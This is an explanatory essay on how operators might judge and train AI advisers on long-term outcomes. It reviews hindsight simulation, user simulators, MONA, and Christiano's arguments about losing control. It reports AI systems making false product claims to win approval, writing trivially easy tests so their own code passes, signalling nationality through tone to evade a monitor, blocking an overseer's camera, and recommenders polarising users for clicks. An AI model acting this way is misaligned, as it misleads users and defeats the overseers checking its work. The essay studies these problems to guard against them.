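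For some kinds of advice, the best early indicator may be a fact about the choice itself. Suppose an adviser steers someone towards a pension fund that charges 1% a year when a similar fund charges 0.2%. If the investments perform equally well, a sum left in the expensive fund for thirty years will end up about 21% smaller. The user may be delighted with the recommendation and never discover the difference, but the operator can calculate it on the day of the recommendation. The interest rate on a new loan, or the price of a television compared with identical models elsewhere, could be used in the same way. Arithmetic connects these indicators to the outcome, so they rely much less on past correlations than a satisfaction score does. They can't show whether a career change or a difficult conversation was a good idea.

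For advice of that sort, an operator would have to build an index from scratch. It could follow a random sample of users for a year, record how they were doing at the end, and see which answers or behaviour in the first month predicted this. Satisfaction might deserve almost no weight. The operator would also need at least one long experiment to check the index's forecasts, and Sigerson and colleagues think that even a few such experiments are worth running. The operator would then have to wait a year for each kind of advice but not for each new version of the system, at least until a version raised the early indicators without helping anyone.

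## Can simulated consequences replace waiting?

To build an index for career advice, an operator must first follow real users for a year. Liang and colleagues propose avoiding this wait with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After a conversation, a language model simulates what the user does with the advice and how it turns out. An evaluator, either a person or another language model, sees this simulated result before rating the advice. Engineers then train the adviser on these ratings.

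In a 2024 version of the paper, Liang and colleagues analysed what happens if people give their ratings later. That approach requires waiting, and it also raises an ethical problem, because some people would have to act on bad advice so that the adviser could learn from it. By contrast, simulated users can make a bad investment thousands of times without anyone losing money.

### Foresight and hindsight

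Liang and colleagues call the forecast behind an immediate rating the foresight value:

$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world when the conversation ends, including facts the user can't see, such as the resolution of a television they might buy. $z$ is the user's state of mind, and $EU(s, z)$ is the utility the user can expect from then on. The foresight value averages this utility over $b$, the user's beliefs about the world, so it measures how well things will go if those beliefs are right. The conversation shapes those beliefs, so an adviser can raise its rating by making the user too optimistic.

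The hindsight value uses the simulator's beliefs instead:

$$\overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

$P^W$ gives the probability that the simulator assigns to each state of the world, and $z^W$ is the information the simulator has. The user's state of mind still appears inside the brackets because it affects what the user does. A shopper who wrongly thinks a television has 8K resolution will still buy it, but that belief no longer makes the purchase turn out better in the simulation.

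In an invented example, a shopper needs an 8K television, and one model has a 20% chance of being 8K. Buying it is worth 1 if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant admits the uncertainty, the shopper buys nothing and the assistant scores 0. If the assistant says the television is definitely 8K, the shopper buys it, and the assistant's score depends on whose beliefs are used to calculate it.

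| Whose beliefs set the score | Probability that the television is 8K | Score for the false assurance |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper, who believes the assistant | 95% | 0.90 |
| A simulator that hasn't seen the conversation | 20% | −0.60 |
| A simulator that has seen the conversation and accepts the claim | 95% | 0.90 |
| A simulator that overrates the television for its own reasons | 60% | 0.20 |

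The third row shows why the simulation must be independent of what the adviser said. If the simulator uses the adviser's claim about the resolution, the false assurance scores as well as it did with the shopper. Liang and colleagues prevent this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt when it simulates the consequences. They argue that even an inaccurate simulator then gives the adviser no incentive to distort the forecast, because nothing the adviser says can change it.

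This is right, but the last row shows that the adviser can still steer shoppers towards televisions that the simulator overrates, even though it can't cause the simulator to overrate them. Training would reward this steering. The evaluator also still sees the conversation when giving the rating, so it might rate a charming adviser higher than the results justify.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. Suppose each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and the evaluator sees $N$ steps. The estimated difference in value between two advisers is then wrong by at most

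$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst results possible in a single step. Without the factor $\gamma^{N+1}$, this would be the largest difference that could ever arise, so $\gamma^{N+1}$ is the share that may remain unseen. If each step is a month and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a year of hindsight leaves up to 25% unseen. For a pension, where distant years matter more, $\gamma$ might be 0.99, and a year would leave up to 88% unseen. The proof assumes that the evaluator sees what really happens, so it doesn't say how much harm an inaccurate simulator can do.

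### Training on simulated shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a chatbot helped a customer choose among three products in a category such as televisions or laptops. Each product had a price and eight features. The chatbot could see these, but its information sometimes left a feature unspecified. The customer had one essential requirement and had to ask the chatbot which products met it.

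True utility ran from −1 to 1. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one case, two televisions had the required 8K resolution, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the first scored 1, and buying the second would have scored 0.77.

The advisers were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from 2023 and 2024. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the feedback, so no people took part in the training. For each task, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. In the immediate version, the simulated customer compared the conversations straight away. In the hindsight version, it first chose a product and learned whether it met the requirement, then made the comparison.

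With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task, with satisfaction converted to the same scale as utility.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

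An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, although they were almost perfectly satisfied with the service. They would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback, utility was positive but low. An average of 1 was impossible because in some cases no product met the requirement and the best advice was to buy nothing. A second training method, which learns directly from the comparisons without a reward model, gave similar results, with an average utility of −0.51 without hindsight feedback and 0.18 with it. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern with Llama-3-8B.

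Training on the shopping task also changed Llama-3-8B's scores on general tests of truthfulness. On one test of whether it could spot invented claims in answers to questions, its accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training on hindsight feedback. Hindsight feedback therefore mainly avoided the drop that immediate feedback caused on that test. On another set of tests for invented claims, hindsight feedback raised average accuracy from 44% to 50%.

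### Two hundred real people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States to try the two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each person had one shopping task with an assigned requirement. They asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

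| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings showed no meaningful difference between the two versions, but once people knew how their purchases had turned out, the difference was more than a full point. Immediate ratings were correlated with true utility for the version trained on hindsight, while the researchers found no significant correlation for the other version. This suggests that ratings are a better guide when the adviser has not learned to inflate them.

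The study provides good evidence that training on simulated outcomes can help real people, at least in a simple shopping task. But participants were not spending their own money or buying things they wanted, and the chatbot's replies were written in advance. The study used only ten scenarios, each with ten people per version, so the results depend heavily on those scenarios. Participants also learned how the purchase turned out moments after making it, so the study didn't test whether simulation can replace months of waiting.

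### How approval training inflated forecasts

In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at how the chatbots misled shoppers. They used the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. They took the cheapest product in each shopping scenario and varied the information the chatbot had about the feature the customer wanted.

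When Llama-3-8B had no information about the feature, it claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after training on immediate feedback. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions to estimate what it believed. Its answers suggest that training mainly made it less likely to report the facts, rather than confusing it about them.

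Training also increased statements that are literally true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. After allowing for other kinds of misleading language, shoppers who received such statements scored about 0.49 lower on true utility before training and 0.89 lower after it. This is a correlation, but it suggests that accuracy checks would miss some of the most harmful advice, as they would have with the sponsored books. Hindsight feedback could catch it if the customer ended up with an unsuitable product.

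*Machine Bullshit* strengthens the evidence for the problem more than for the remedy. It uses the Llama models from the earlier project, so it is not an independent replication, and its main experiments don't test whether hindsight training reduces misleading statements. The experiments also include larger models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the researchers only changed those models' prompts and did not train them.

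### An easy case for simulation

The tasks suited the method unusually well. Each had a known right answer, and the list of features determined whether a purchase would turn out well. The simulator had to look up a fact about the television, not predict how someone would feel about it in three years. The method's success when the adviser's own model ran the simulation is also less impressive, because a simulator can share the adviser's errors about the world, but those errors matter little when the relevant facts are on a list.

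Errors shared by the adviser and the simulator would matter more for health advice. Suppose both learned from the same websites that a useless supplement cures insomnia. The adviser recommends it, the simulated patient sleeps better, and the evaluator gives the advice the highest rating. Keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt doesn't help, because the simulator had already learned the false claim. A simulator from another company might share fewer of the adviser's errors, but it could still have learned this one from the same sources.

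Even in the shopping task, hindsight did not reveal every kind of bad advice. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained on hindsight said that only the $950 model met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome showed that the racks were adjustable, so it gave the customer no reason to complain about overpaying by $180.

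Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this form of hindsight can still encourage the adviser to hide information, because the evaluator learns nothing about the products the customer didn't buy. They also tried "oracle hindsight", which reveals everything, and it narrowed the gap between satisfaction and true utility. A simulation can include all of this information, which real customers never have. This is an advantage over waiting, since a customer might own the dishwasher for ten years without learning about the cheaper one.

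### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Hindsight simulation needs a realistic user as well as a realistic outcome, because the consequences of advice depend on whether people follow it. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each one. The simulated customer chose the same chatbot as the majority in all ten, and its decisions about what to buy matched people's 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to establish high accuracy. A simulated customer that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still have about a 6% chance of agreeing in all ten.

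Larger comparisons have found bigger differences. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators took the customer's role in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The researchers scored the simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely their behaviour, success rates and ratings matched people's. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

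The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They gave more information at the start than real customers and complained less when things went wrong. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-5.1 also rated the overall quality of conversations higher than people did, by 18% of the scale. Hindsight simulation partly avoids these inflated ratings because it compares two conversations. Leniency that raises both ratings equally cancels out, but leniency towards a particular fault, such as overconfidence, would not.

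The people in this study were also playing a part, since the researchers told them what to ask for. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used real customers deciding whether to spend their own money. The study drew on 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children, and the parent paid in 793 of them. Chen gave a language model the first part of a real conversation, asked it to write the parent's next message, and compared that message with the real one.

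The simulator was fairly accurate for parents who went on to pay, but it made the others seem much more interested than they were. For example, where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. Parents who never paid showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages, while their simulated versions did so in 13.5%. The real parents seemed to be considering a purchase in 21.9% of messages, compared with 40.1% in the simulation.

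The gap was largest after a sales pitch, when real customers seemed to be considering a purchase 45% of the time and simulated customers 75%. An adviser trained on such simulated customers could learn to overestimate how well pressure works. Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient removed most of the average error, but made the simulated versions of parents who did pay too resistant. The change made the simulator's responses more negative without improving its predictions of who would leave.

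Chen's findings come from one unusual service, and a language model classified the messages. The simulators didn't increase the share of messages in which customers were about to buy. This result is somewhat reassuring for hindsight simulation, which depends on the final decision. But Chen tested only one message at a time, and the extra interest might lead to extra purchases over a whole simulated conversation.

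Better models alone may not solve this. Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to improve as AI gets better at predicting consequences, which seems likely for facts about products, loans or medicines. But Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users, except in OpenAI's GPT series. Training a model specifically for the task may help. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulators that learned to predict users' ratings, and whose predictions improved as the models grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters. Training on ratings alone gave the best predictions but the least realistic conversations.

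An average can also hide differences between users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier findings that tests with simulated users obscure disparities between demographic groups. This is a serious weakness for advice, because a recommendation that suits most people may badly hurt a few. If the simulated users are all patient and well informed, the adviser will never learn in training what happens to users who are not.

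### Outcomes that nobody has observed

How far a simulation can replace waiting depends on what is already known about the consequences. The cost of a pension fund's fees over thirty years follows from arithmetic, so a simulator could show an evaluator the result today. Where many people have already made a similar choice, a simulator could learn from their records. For example, it could use the records of people who retrained as nurses to give a reasonable range of outcomes for the next person considering it. This would be a forecast from past cases, much like a surrogate index, and would have similar weaknesses.

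Some outcomes have no past cases. For example, nobody has yet observed what happens to people who take most of their personal decisions to a chatbot for twenty years. A simulator can write a detailed story about such a person, but it would be based on guesses from other kinds of experience. An evaluator might find the story more convincing than a bare forecast, even though it contains no more evidence. Training on many such stories would teach the adviser to give advice that works under the simulator's assumptions.

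Evidence about long-term outcomes is often missing because nobody collected it. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies offer an optional mode trained and judged on users' long-term well-being, with measures such as regret and progress towards goals. Simulation can't replace those measurements, because without them nobody can check whether simulated regret resembles real regret.

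Work on newer models has so far used parts of the idea. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how software and search tools will respond to an AI agent. Such tools are easier to simulate than people, whose preferences vary. People also often leave their wishes unclear, as the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes. *From Topology to Trajectory* (2026) applies hindsight to supply chain decisions. A language model scores each decision immediately, then scores it again after later effects appear, such as tariffs that make a cheap contract a poor choice. The second score becomes the reward signal.

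*ReLiveGym* (2026) replays real events instead of inventing outcomes. An AI agent makes commitments each simulated day, then receives a record of how its earlier ones turned out. An operator could test some kinds of advice this way. For example, it could ask an AI adviser to recommend investments using only information from 2015, then show an evaluator what happened over the next ten years. The training data would have to exclude those years, or the adviser could recommend the winners from memory. Replay also works only where the record shows what would have happened under different advice. Share prices show this for investments, but there is no such record for someone who left a job and wants to know how their life would have gone if they had stayed.

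No published study appears to have used Liang and colleagues' full method to train a current commercial model, or to have followed real users for months afterwards. The abstract of their paper in a conference's July 2026 proceedings listed the same three kinds of advice as before. An operator could run the missing experiment fairly simply by training two versions of a modern adviser, one on immediate ratings and one on simulated hindsight, assigning them to users at random, and asking those users six months later how the advice had worked out.

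Such follow-ups could also keep the simulator accurate. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system that proposes research ideas and gets its rewards from a second model's predictions of how well they would work. On ideas the researchers had tried, those predictions picked the better of two 61–69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers regularly corrected the predictor with real results, including 236 runs in one round, which made it overestimate rewards less than an uncorrected version did. An operator could simulate the consequences of every conversation and correct the simulator with the real outcomes of a few hundred. But the first corrections for a year-long outcome would take a year to arrive, whereas a research idea can be tested quickly.

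## Is it safer to train an adviser on long-term outcomes?

After waiting a year, an operator could know how thousands of users fared after taking its adviser's recommendations. It could use these results to decide which version of the adviser to keep, or it could train the adviser on them by rewarding advice that turned out well. Such training may bring dangers of its own, even though it seems the natural cure for flattery and the other faults of short-term metrics. A system rewarded for results a year away can raise its reward through anything that happens during that year, including changes to the user and to the evidence the operator sees.

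### How late corrections could produce longer-term aims

In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that most of AI's power would come from systems with short-term goals, which pose less risk of escaping human control. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, replied that people trying to build such systems could accidentally build ones with long-term goals.

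Christiano gives the example of an AI system that writes software for a business. The business can give process-based feedback by reading the code, asking the system to explain its decisions, and judging those decisions without running the code. Or it can give outcome-based feedback by running the code and seeing what users say in the first hour. Christiano expects businesses to need outcome-based feedback often, because running an engineer's code is a very useful test, and it matters more as the engineer's decisions become harder to evaluate.

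Outcome-based feedback rewards results that look good, regardless of how they were achieved. Code that falsifies logs or loses users' complaints can score as well as code that works. Similarly, if an operator judges a debt adviser by how many users report problems within a month, recommending a loan with no payments due for the first two months scores very well, even if users later struggle to repay it.

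Suppose the business discovers the tampering later, perhaps because users stop coming back. It labels those cases as failures and trains the system on them, and the tampering seems to stop. Christiano points out that the system may have learned not to tamper, or only not to tamper in ways that someone would catch later. Both would score equally well in training. But a system that learned to avoid being caught later has to take account of events long after its task is over, so it now has longer-term aims than anyone wanted. If the business keeps training away every failure it finds, it may eventually be left with failures that it can't find or can't correct.

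Christiano compares this to overfitting, where a model matches its training data so closely that it makes mistakes on new cases. The business wants a system that does nothing bad, but it trains the system on whether anyone eventually noticed something bad. These two criteria agree on every example in the training data and differ only when something bad happens that nobody notices.

He adds that the same thing could happen without any training on late failures. For example, if 5% of AI systems had long-term goals and 95% had short-term ones, the short-term systems would take every chance to tamper, so people would catch and discard them. The long-term systems would survive because they would behave well while anyone might be checking.

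This is a thought experiment, and Christiano offered only a "wild guess" of a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem with roughly the techniques of the time. After Williams and colleagues filtered their booking chatbot's training data, it replaced one fault with another that was harder to detect, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it acquired longer-term aims.

### The case for short, well-defined goals

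Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if it leads to a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design. A long-term goal needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out, such as a plan to maximise a company's value over ten years. They expect AI to be far more useful for short-term goals. If they are right, businesses would lose little by never training AI on long-term outcomes.

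One of their reasons is that the world is hard to predict. A sophisticated weather model is much better than a simple rule at predicting tomorrow's weather but barely better for a day next month, and they think the same is true of business strategy. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which the heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. If sheer intelligence helped much with long-term planning, they argue, company heads would score higher. Christiano considered this the weakest part of the essay because companies choose their leaders imperfectly and for many other qualities, including experience, so the scores are weak evidence of how much intelligence helps.

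Another reason is that long horizons make training difficult. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the share of attempts that produce a useful signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% risk per step, 60% of ten-step attempts reach the end, but only 8% of fifty-step attempts do. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to keep training powerful systems on short-term objectives.

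They also doubt that such training would produce long-term goals by itself. For example, an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future code might gain by writing one faulty test, accepting a low score now in return for easy high scores later. But if training rewards each task separately, the system is never rewarded for this sacrifice and has no reason to learn it. They concede in a footnote that long-term goals could still arise by accident, though they think preventing this would be easier than giving a system good long-term goals.

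Christiano was less sure. A system that had somehow acquired a long-term goal would have a reason to score well in training, because a low score might lead training to change the goal. Many different long-term goals would therefore produce the same excellent scores. He thought there was about a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem that simple fixes wouldn't solve.

In their essay, Barak and Edelman imagine an AI adviser that suggests selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and explains why. Managers can follow the reasoning, make the decision themselves and check the market share afterwards. An AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy that nobody could explain and that worked only if the company trusted it for years. Using AI as an adviser is sensible in a business that tracks its market share every month, but this model fits personal advice less well. Nobody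 can test a recommendation to change careers in advance, the way engineers can test a bridge's design, so much advice counts as a long-term task by Barak and Edelman's own definition.

### Would companies notice?

A commenter in the same discussion objected that Christiano's scenario requires businesses to ignore the problem he describes. Even a superhuman system would struggle to hide its harm every time, so people would discover some of it and become alarmed. The business using the system would also suffer much of the harm. Climate change is hard to solve because polluters don't suffer most of the damage they cause, the commenter argued, whereas a misaligned AI system is more like a dishonest employee or shoddy accounting, which companies spend a lot of money to prevent.

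Christiano agreed that tampering would almost certainly hurt profits, but he argued that a company can train away the visible problem without fixing its cause. He thought companies would probably adopt a proper solution if it were fairly easy, but that competition would otherwise push them towards the quick fix. Teams willing to accept the quick fix would get ahead, and others would reason that "if we don't do this someone else will".

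The strength of the objection depends on who suffers from the failure. It is persuasive for software, because a company soon notices when its own website breaks. It is weaker for bad advice that users never notice, because the operator then has little reason to apply even the quick fix.

### Raising the reward by changing the user

A system trained on long-term results can also improve its score without falsifying anything, by making its users easier to please. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated this with users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to be offered. Users with certain tastes also made more predictable choices, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement with the next item and another to maximise engagement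 over the whole series of recommendations. They calculated how well the chosen items would have suited the tastes users had at the start, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| What training rewarded | Engagement | Fit with original tastes | Fit with tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole series | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
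| Next item, plus both kinds of fit | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Whole series, plus both kinds of fit | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got much more engagement than the short-horizon one by shifting users to new tastes. Judged by users' original preferences, the items they ended up choosing had no value on average. The short-horizon recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. A short horizon therefore isn't enough to protect users' preferences, because a system can change people even when it isn't rewarded for doing so.

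Rewarding the recommender for fit as well largely solved the problem, but engagement fell by 30%. However, this approach requires someone to decide which changes are acceptable. A good adviser should change some preferences, for example by persuading a user to start saving, and a penalty on change would discourage that too. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, which may not be true of every real system.

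Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found a more elaborate strategy. Their recommender showed each simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for clicks. Drawing on research into social media, they designed partisan users to become more attached to their own side when shown articles from the other. The recommender learned to use roughly the first quarter of the series to identify a user's politics. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked but which made them more left-wing. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise centrists, so it recommended what they already liked.

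A rough calculation shows why the horizon matters. One of the simulated users began by clicking 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, and no click rate could go above 75%. Suppose that seven right-wing articles were enough to push this user to the limit. (That number is invented.) Over $n$ articles, the expected clicks are

$$\text{left-wing articles only: } 0.4n \qquad\qquad \text{polarise first: } 0.7 + 0.75\,(n - 7)$$

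The two strategies break even at 13 articles. Polarising the user loses about one click over ten articles and gains about six over 30. Extending the horizon from ten articles to 30 would therefore make manipulation the better strategy, even though the reward for each click is the same.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared their recommender with a simple one that tried sources at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most popular. The simple one earned similar rewards, so manipulation was hardly necessary for good results, yet their recommender learned it every time they repeated the training. The simulation is very small, and they don't claim that it shows how often real recommenders manipulate users.

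A recommender can also seem to improve by changing who its users are. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gives the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive away moderates. The remaining audience likes the articles more, so the recommender appears to perform better. An adviser could similarly improve its average one-year result by discouraging people with difficult problems from using it.

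Recorded outcomes such as debts, wages or test results are safer training targets than people's opinions. If an operator trains a financial adviser on how satisfied people feel with their finances after a year, the adviser can raise its reward by lowering their ambitions, but it can't reduce their debts that way. Recorded outcomes are still imperfect targets, since an adviser could reduce someone's debts by telling them to skip dental care.

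### A short horizon with a far-sighted judge

Process-based feedback avoids rewarding an adviser for what happens to its users. A financial expert, for example, could judge whether a recommendation was sound given what the adviser knew, without learning how it turned out. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that judging each step isn't enough if training also passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The system then learns to take steps that look good and also lead to high rewards later, whether or not the means are legitimate.

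Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that link. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ to maximise its own reward plus all expected later rewards, while MONA counts only two rewards given for the action itself:

$$\text{ordinary: } r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j) \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

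Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Suppose a financial adviser could get a better rating next year by persuading a user today not to keep records of their losses. Ordinary training would credit today's suggestion with next year's rating and so reinforce it. Under MONA, the adviser's reward for the suggestion depends only on the overseer's opinion of it, and an overseer would see no merit in the suggestion, even without working out the adviser's motive.

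Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. In the first setting, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned a reward if the code passed those tests. This is almost exactly the situation of Barak and Edelman's imaginary programmer. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, its code scored lower on its own tests but higher on the thorough ones. The result supports Barak and Edelman's claim that rewarding each task separately removes the reason to cheat. It also shows that cheating can appear when training links just two steps.

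In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then used only its summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The correct answer was always to approve Welsh applicants and reject English ones, but the model was supposed to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through tone instead, describing a Welsh applicant's finances more kindly than those of an English applicant with identical figures. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

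The monitor doesn't seem to have taught the model to hide anything, although this looks like Christiano's system that learns not to get caught. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality only through its tone. The reward for the final decision gave the model the incentive to pass on the information.

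The third setting was a simple grid in which a program had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With longer horizons, programs more often learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. But when the overseer's judgements were unreliable, a somewhat longer horizon helped the program do its task. Even with very unreliable judgements, some horizons let the program perform well without cheating.

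### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to experts, so an overseer would have marked it down, but it turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on them, because the risks were still low and better monitoring would probably be enough.

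MONA also doesn't prevent faults that occur within a single step. The researchers say it can't solve sycophancy, since a flattering reply earns approval immediately. Chatbots trained on ratings of single replies already have a short horizon, but they lack a judge who considers the long-term effects of each reply. Replacing the user's rating with an independent expert's would help, but the adviser would still have an incentive to make its advice sound better to the expert than it is.

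MONA therefore conflicts with Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation. Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future superhuman systems, using foresight alone and dealing with sycophancy in other ways would be safer. They tested an idea similar to hindsight simulation in the loan setting, basing approval on what a separate, unchanging model decided after reading the summary. Cheating came back because the system learned to sway that model through its tone. An adviser could influence a simulated customer in a similar way, since the customer acts on what the adviser has told it. For current advisers, though, hindsight simulation may well be worth the risk, because flattery is a proven problem while elaborate multi-step schemes are mostly a prediction.

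A small later study suggests that the quality of MONA's overseer matters a great deal. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, first checked the original researchers' released data for the grid task, where ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time and MONA with a perfect overseer never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a model trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. With the best version of this overseer, the agent still never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer.

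Heath trained that version for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, so the program had barely learned to push a box and had little chance to learn to cheat. Most results also come from a single run. The study therefore leaves open whether a realistic overseer would be both safe and useful, and human experts on debt or careers are also far from perfect.

### Does choosing between versions avoid the problem?

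An operator could train its adviser on experts' judgements and use long-term outcomes only to decide which finished version to keep. No piece of advice would then earn a reward for what happened a year later. This is safer than training on the outcomes directly, but selection is also a form of optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training with selection and finds that both can exploit a flawed score.

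The main difference is how far they can go. Training can make a very rare behaviour common, while selection can only pick from what is already there. For the best-scoring of $n$ answers drawn from one model, Wahi gives a known limit on how far selection can shift the model's behaviour:

$$\text{shift} \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The limit is 1.4 for ten candidates and only 5.9 for a thousand.

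Choosing between versions of an adviser should work roughly the same way. If one version in a thousand happens to do well by hiding its failures, an operator that tests ten versions has at most a 1% chance of launching such a version. But Wahi warns that even a small shift can be harmful if the bad behaviour is already fairly common. In Christiano's example, 5% of systems have long-term goals. Ten versions would include at least one such system 40% of the time, and if the others had all been caught misbehaving, the operator would choose it.

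The effects of selection can also accumulate. If each year's winner becomes the starting point for next year's versions, the process resembles selective breeding, and engineers will learn which kinds of change tend to win. Even editing a system's instructions can exploit a score. Wahi reports that a revised prompt raised the share of explanations an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the AI judge favoured, although the system was no better at identifying defects.

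An operator can limit this by comparing only a few versions of the adviser and by looking for the cause of a bad long-term result instead of training on it. The operator should also choose between versions based on outcomes for users, not its own profit.

Wahi recommends keeping some evidence of quality separate from the score that guides optimisation. An operator might choose between versions of an adviser by comparing users' debts after a year, and also have independent experts review a sample of cases without letting their verdicts affect the choice. If debts fell while the reviews got worse, the operator would know something was wrong with the debt measure. Once it also used the reviews to choose versions, it would need a new check.

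## Could many such advisers together cause a catastrophe?

If bad advice leads a million people to each buy a slightly worse television, the total harm is large but not catastrophic. Bad advice is more dangerous when it affects the decisions through which a society notices and corrects its mistakes, such as how people vote, what regulators investigate and which causes donors support. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes how people could gradually lose control of such decisions to AI.

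In the first part of Christiano's essay, which he calls "going out with a whimper", AI systems pursue easily measured goals that stand in for what people want. The catastrophe is that humanity permanently loses the ability to steer its own future. This needn't involve extinction or even poverty, and Christiano expects people to get richer for a while. In the second part, AI systems learn to seek influence for themselves.

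### The argument in five steps

Christiano compares two ways of advising Bob, a voter. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would help create the society he wants can't rely on trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. They have to understand the question and know why their approach should lead to a good answer. Bob might be equally satisfied with either conversation.

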